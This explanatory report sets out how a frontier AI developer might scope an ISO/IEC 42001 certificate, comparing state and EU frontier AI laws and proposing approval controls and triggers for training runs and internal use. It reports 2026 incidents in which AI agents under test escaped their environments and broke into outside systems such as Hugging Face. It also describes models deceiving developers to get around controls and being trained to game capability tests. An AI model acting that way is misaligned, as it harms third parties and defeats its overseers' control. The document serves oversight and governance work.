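Under clause 4.2, the developer must determine which interested parties are relevant to its management system, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address through the system. A note to clause 4.1 lists applicable laws and regulators' decisions among the external issues the developer may have to consider. The developer could decide to leave a legal duty to its lawyers rather than address it through the management system. But an auditor can ask to see that decision, and if the developer lists a law on internal use but excludes internal use from its scope, it should be able to explain who handles the duty.

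ISO/IEC define an interested party as any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. This includes not only customers and regulators but also, for example, the operator of a website that a developer's agents could break into.

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

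A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights, manages the risks of internal use, and reviews risks when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

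### When the duties begin

Suppose the invented developer qualifies as a large frontier developer, works partly in New York and Illinois, and plans to use 1.8 × 10^26 operations in its 90-day run.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which has been in force since January 2026. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the specified amount of computing. The invented developer would therefore qualify on day 1, even if it had never trained such a model. It could argue that the model becomes a frontier model only when the run passes 10^26 operations, which would happen on day 50 if the run used computing at a steady rate. That argument might delay duties tied to this model, but not the company's duty to have a framework.

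New York's duties start earlier. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement, so the invented developer would have to file before day 1. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts, but not the runs under way. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, confirm that an amendment signed in 2026 is the final version of the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

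The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar filing from the same date. The company must renew it every year, rather than every two years as in New York. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start on 1 January 2028.

In all three states, the company must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The invented developer would normally send at least one summary during its 120 days of internal use. It would not have to publish a transparency report on the model until day 211, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party.

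The EU's AI Act is less clear about when duties begin. Its rules for general-purpose models refer to models that a provider places on the market. Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that these rules can still apply to a model that never leaves the company. Article 3(11) treats supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the invented developer's duties would have begun by day 91, when 50 staff get a coding assistant, at least if some of them work in the EU.

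The Act's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, including development. The Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so it can apply to the training of a model meant for sale. Whether it applies to a purely internal model depends on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

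| Law | When it takes effect | Start of training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Filing before development; published framework | The same | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Filing before development; published framework from 2028 | The same | The same |
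| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Risk assessment for models the Act covers | Probably covered, on Kwon and Casper's reading | Detailed report on the model |

The state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. Most categories of incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to produce that behaviour. The theft of credentials and code from Hugging Face would have to be reported only if it fitted this category. A developer that wants its management system to cover such break-ins needs its own, broader definition of an incident.

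### The EU's exemptions for research and testing

Two provisions of the AI Act could exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering a model built to study a safety problem but not the use of AI to speed up work on commercial models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. According to MLex (2026), a legal news service, this exemption explicitly does not cover real-world testing.

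The break-ins of 2026 are hard to classify because the companies meant to run closed tests, but their agents acted on real systems. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports two views on whether the EU AI Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed European Commission official agrees that the Commission will not enforce it during testing, but says the Commission can step in once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

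The official gave a good reason for the EU to take an interest in the case, but a weaker one for treating the escaped model as "placed on the market". Internal use may be a better basis for saying so. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A model might already have been covered if a company was using it for its own work before the escape, but the developer has a better claim to the exemption if the model existed only for tests.

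Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the research exemption covered models that break out of their test environments. By 6 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each answered two requests for information from the Commission, which had asked how many incidents took place, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month. 黃 notes that the exemption may not protect the companies if the Commission treats the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

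A developer can include its test environments in its scope now, record the dispute as an external issue under clause 4.1, and review that entry when the Commission decides.

### Gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the frontier AI laws and proposals of 2025, including unclear coverage of internal use. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", and Illinois later adopted the same word without a definition. The invented developer has 50 internal users on day 91 and 900 on day 180, and the laws don't specify when that use becomes extensive.

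Another gap is that companies assess a model at particular moments while the model keeps changing. The state laws let each company decide which modifications are substantial enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code is more responsive, because giving a model new tools or more computing power during use can require an updated assessment. But the provider still judges whether a change is material, so many small changes can add up without triggering one.

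Kwon and Casper also found that regulators cannot independently learn which internal models exist or what they can do. This gap has since narrowed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer then publishes a redacted report. In Europe, the Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex.

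Those powers help only once officials know what to ask. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Parliament learned of an agent's escape "from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. The first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028.

A developer can close the first two gaps itself by defining extensive use and listing the changes that reopen an assessment. It also has a legal reason to describe its certificate accurately. The state laws require the published framework to explain how the company incorporates international standards, so the framework may well mention ISO/IEC 42001. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a framework cited the certificate as evidence of safe internal use, but the scope covered only a chat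 service, the company could have difficulty defending the statement.

### Two scope statements

Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* offers two sample statements, both for a company that acts as an AI provider and deploys, monitors and improves the models behind one product. A version for the invented developer might read:

> The AI management system of the Developer, as AI provider, covers the deployment, monitoring and improvement of its chat service and programming interface. It excludes model training, capability research and the use of unreleased models. The statement of applicability is version 1.0.

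The second sentence isn't in Sensiba's samples, but it stops readers from assuming the certificate covers more than it does. However, the certification body could reject the scope because of it, since pretraining is probably a significant process behind the chat service. Deleting the sentence would make the scope easier to approve without changing what the developer intended to cover.

Sensiba notes that a scope can include systems in development or testing. A wider statement could name them directly:

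> This scope covers the AI management system of the Developer, and of each affiliate that trains or studies AI models, in their roles as AI producer, AI provider and AI customer, for:
>
> (a) training AI models, including models not intended for release, and storing their checkpoints;
>
> (b) capability research, including experiments that lead to no product, and reviewing research findings before their use in a large training run;
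>
> (c) testing models, including overseeing tests that outside partners run;
>
> (d) internal use of released and unreleased models by employees, contractors and automated processes;
>
> (e) providing the chat service and programming interface.
>
> The scope covers all sites where this work takes place, as listed in the annex. The applicable statement of applicability is version 2.0.

Each item addresses a problem that a shorter description would leave open. "Not intended for release" covers models like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face. Naming research findings adds something that most Annex A controls would miss. Including "contractors" means the developer must decide whether a setting for internal users should also apply to thousands of people at outside vendors. Listing the AI customer role makes it harder to leave out the controls on use.

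A certification body might reject item (b) on the ground that ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI systems, and research findings are not AI systems. The developer could still govern research through its management system, but the certificate would have to omit it. The developer should then publicly state that its management system covers research but its certificate does not, because readers would otherwise assume that both do.

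### Four controls to add

To require testing of a model during training, the developer has to add its own controls to its statement of applicability, because naming training in the scope doesn't create that requirement. Each entry below lists the control's owner, the event that triggers it, the record it leaves, and the evidence an auditor could use to check that record.

| Added control | Owner | Trigger | Record | Audit evidence |
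|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a large run | Chief executive, advised by the heads of training and security | A planned run would use more than a tenth of the computing in the company's largest run so far, or testers expect a new dangerous capability | Capability forecast, new training methods, security measures, limits for pausing, and the name of the person who can pause the run | Approval dated before the first job in the computing cluster's log; a search of that log for large runs without approval |
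| Tests at set checkpoints | Head of testing, who does not report to the head of training | Days 30, 60 and 90; earlier if results exceed the forecast | Checkpoint identifier, results, the limits in force, and a signed decision to continue or pause | Test logs matched to the checkpoint; the history of any change to the limits; an interview with a tester |
| Review before first internal use | Head of security | Anyone outside the training and testing teams is about to get access to a new model or a version with fewer safeguards | Test results, permitted users, data and tasks, monitoring, and an expiry date | First access in the logs compared with the approval date; the current user list; a refused request |
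| Review when an agent gains permissions | Head of infrastructure | An agent is about to gain internet access, start experiments, change shared code, read model weights or start other agents | The permission, the reason for it, the worst likely misuse, monitoring, and an expiry date | A list of the agent's actual permissions, taken from the system and compared with the approvals |

Each entry also needs a justification that links it to a risk. For checkpoint tests, the developer might write, "The model could learn to break into computer systems before training ends, and a thief could steal the checkpoint." An auditor could then ask whether the tests measure that ability and whether access to checkpoints changes once the model has it.

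Who owns the checkpoint tests matters as much as the tests themselves. If the head of training owned them, the person responsible for finishing on time would also decide whether a bad result justified stopping. Separating the roles puts any disagreement on record, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the chief executive may want the model just as much.

At the invented developer, these controls would lead to six dated decisions: an approval before day 1, tests on days 30, 60 and 90, a review before 50 staff get the coding assistant on day 91, and another review before the agent can start experiments on day 130. The expansion to 900 staff on day 180 would need a seventh only if it exceeded the users or data permitted in an earlier review.

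### Choosing the triggers

Computing power is an attractive trigger because a developer can estimate it before a run starts and an auditor can check it in the cluster's logs. The state laws also count later training toward the total, so a company can't avoid the trigger by dividing one long run into several small ones.

The threshold can miss a highly capable model. If the invented developer halved the computing it needed, its next model could be just as capable after 9 × 10^25 operations, and a control that applied only above 10^26 would not require approval for the run.

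California is reviewing its threshold. Under the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both criteria favour a threshold based on computing over one based on capability, even though capability is closer to what makes a model dangerous. The department can only recommend a change. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California State Assembly.

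A capability trigger starts a review when a model reaches a certain score on a test, for example by breaking into a practice network. It works for an efficient model as well as an expensive one. But the developer learns the score only after some training, and the score is only as reliable as the test. Kwon and Casper also warn that a company can train a model to do well on the test without making it safer.

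An access trigger depends on what people or agents can do with the model. It would catch the change on day 130, when the agent can start experiments, but would not detect a dangerous ability in a stored checkpoint that nobody uses.

| Event | Computing above 10^26 | Capability score | New access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more efficient run produces an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations | No review | Review after testing | Review before use |
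| A small experiment finds the method that makes this possible | No review | Probably no review | No review |
| The day 60 checkpoint can find serious security flaws | No new review | Review | No review |
| An agent gets permission to start experiments | No review | No review | Review |
| Someone connects a test environment to the internet by mistake | No review | No review | Review only if the company checks actual access |

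The invented developer therefore needs all three kinds of trigger, with a computing limit lower than the state laws' limit. Under its statement of applicability, a run needs approval if it uses more than a tenth of the computing used in the company's largest run. For a developer whose largest run took 1.8 × 10^26 operations, that limit is 1.8 × 10^25. A fixed fraction is easy to check but would still miss a very efficient small run, so expected capability can also trigger approval.

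None of the triggers in the table applies to the small experiment that produced the better method. To cover this case, the approval record lists any training method that the company has not used in a large run before. The finding is then reviewed before it affects a frontier model, though the researchers can discuss and refine it in the meantime.

For systems already in use, Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing a model uses to produce its answers. This would trigger a review after heavy internal use, even if no single permission had changed. It could also give "extensive" use a measurable meaning. But a thousand agents summarising documents might use more compute than one agent with access to model weights, so the limit should supplement the access reviews.

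The last row of the table needs an automatic check. In Anthropic's incidents, the company believed its models had no internet access, so nobody would have asked a manager to approve it. A program that tries to reach an outside address from each test environment, and stops the test if it connects, would be more useful than another approval step.

### Objections to a wider scope

**Cost** is the easiest objection to measure, at least in part. For the invented developer, moving from the product-only scope to the wider one would add about 15 auditor days to the starting figure for the first audit, and about five a year for surveillance. If each of the six decisions before release took five people three days, they would add 90 working days of staff time. These are small amounts for a company with 1,500 staff.

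Keeping records of experiments and permissions would cost more, and a small company might struggle to do it. To limit the burden on smaller companies, California's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. But a large frontier developer can't avoid much of the cost, because it already has to assess internal use for its published framework, and from 2028 its Illinois auditor will ask for the evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets it match its controls to the risk, so small experiments can have short records.

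**Secrecy** is a better reason to limit what the company publishes than to limit the scope. Including "capability research" in the scope reveals little, since frontier developers are already known to do research. The list of experiments, the thresholds for pausing a training run and the results of dangerous capability tests are much more sensitive.

Illinois law lets a developer require the auditor to read such material on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could use similar arrangements. A register of a company's most capable models would still be worth stealing, so the developer should give those models code names and keep the register off the systems its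 agents can use.

The worry about **slower research** is stronger. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Safety research could suffer too, since researchers sometimes need a model without safeguards to study what it can do. If every such experiment needed the head of security's approval, some researchers would go ahead without it and others would stop running the experiments.

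The developer can approve common kinds of experiment in advance and individually review only those that involve internet access, dangerous tasks or unusually large amounts of computing. Testers can work on a copy of a checkpoint while training continues. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use took 24 hours, which would be less than 1% of the invented developer's 120 days. A fixed deadline for each decision would also help. Requests still undecided by then would go to a more senior manager rather than being approved automatically.

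These measures reduce the delay but don't remove the competitive problem. If a developer pauses a run for a week, a rival with a narrower scope may keep training. Management may then be tempted to raise the limits. That is a reason to put the limits in writing and require approval for any change, and for governments to set some of the rules.

**False reassurance** is the most serious objection. A certificate that names frontier training and research may lead customers or officials to believe that someone outside the company has judged this work safe, when auditors will have checked only a sample of records against rules the company wrote. A careful reader might be more sceptical of a certificate that covered only a chat service, because it left out training.

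A narrow certificate can also mislead people who assume it covers the whole company. A wider one is more useful in practice only if it comes with specific controls. Then a skipped test or an unapproved permission is a failure that the developer has to correct, and an auditor has something definite to check. If the developer adds training to its scope but writes no checkpoint tests or conditions for pausing, the objection holds, and an openly narrow certificate would be better.

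The developer could make the wider certificate less likely to mislead by publishing the full scope, the titles of its added controls, and a plain statement that the auditors did not certify any model as safe. It could also publish how often it paused a run or refused a permission, without revealing the reasons. A company that reports no pauses or refusals over several years may have been careful, or it may have set its limits so high that nothing reached them.

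### How a wide scope can fail

**Vague verbs** can make a scope sound comprehensive while leaving it unclear what the scope covers. "Governance of AI innovation across the company" might include every training run or only the meetings of an ethics committee. "Continuous improvement of AI models", from one of Sensiba's samples, could mean training a new frontier model or adjusting the instructions given to an old one. Each verb needs an object that an auditor can find, such as "training AI models" or "granting permissions to AI agents". "Supporting" and "enabling" are poor choices because almost any activity can support another.

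**A research affiliate** can fall outside the certificate even if the scope says "the whole company". Suppose the invented developer moves its 400 researchers into a separate company, Developer Research, and the certificate still names only the parent. The parent could truthfully say that all its remaining 1,100 staff are in scope, even though the affiliate's capability research has no certified management system. If the affiliate shares the parent's computing clusters, the auditors should examine that connection but might never see the experiments.

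The state laws are harder to avoid this way because they count affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a large frontier developer. A research company with no sales could be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model and its parent earned more than $500 million. The scope should name each affiliate and identify who can order it to stop a run, because the parent's chief executive may not have that authority under the affiliate's own rules.

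**Controls marked "not applicable"** can defeat the purpose of a scope that includes all the right work. The developer might exclude event logs for research models because the models are "temporary", but a temporary model can still attack another company's computers. It might also exclude the controls on responsible use because it "does not buy AI from third parties", but those controls also apply to AI it developed itself. Customers who don't ask for the statement of applicability won't see these exclusions.

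The developer could also keep a control but narrow it until it no longer matters. "Approval before a large run" might apply only to models intended for release, or only to runs above 10^27 operations when the developer has never planned one that large. The statement of applicability would list the control as implemented, and if an auditor asked for examples, the developer would answer that no runs had qualified. The auditor would do better to start with the cluster's logs, pick the largest runs of the past year, and ask why each one did or did not need approval.
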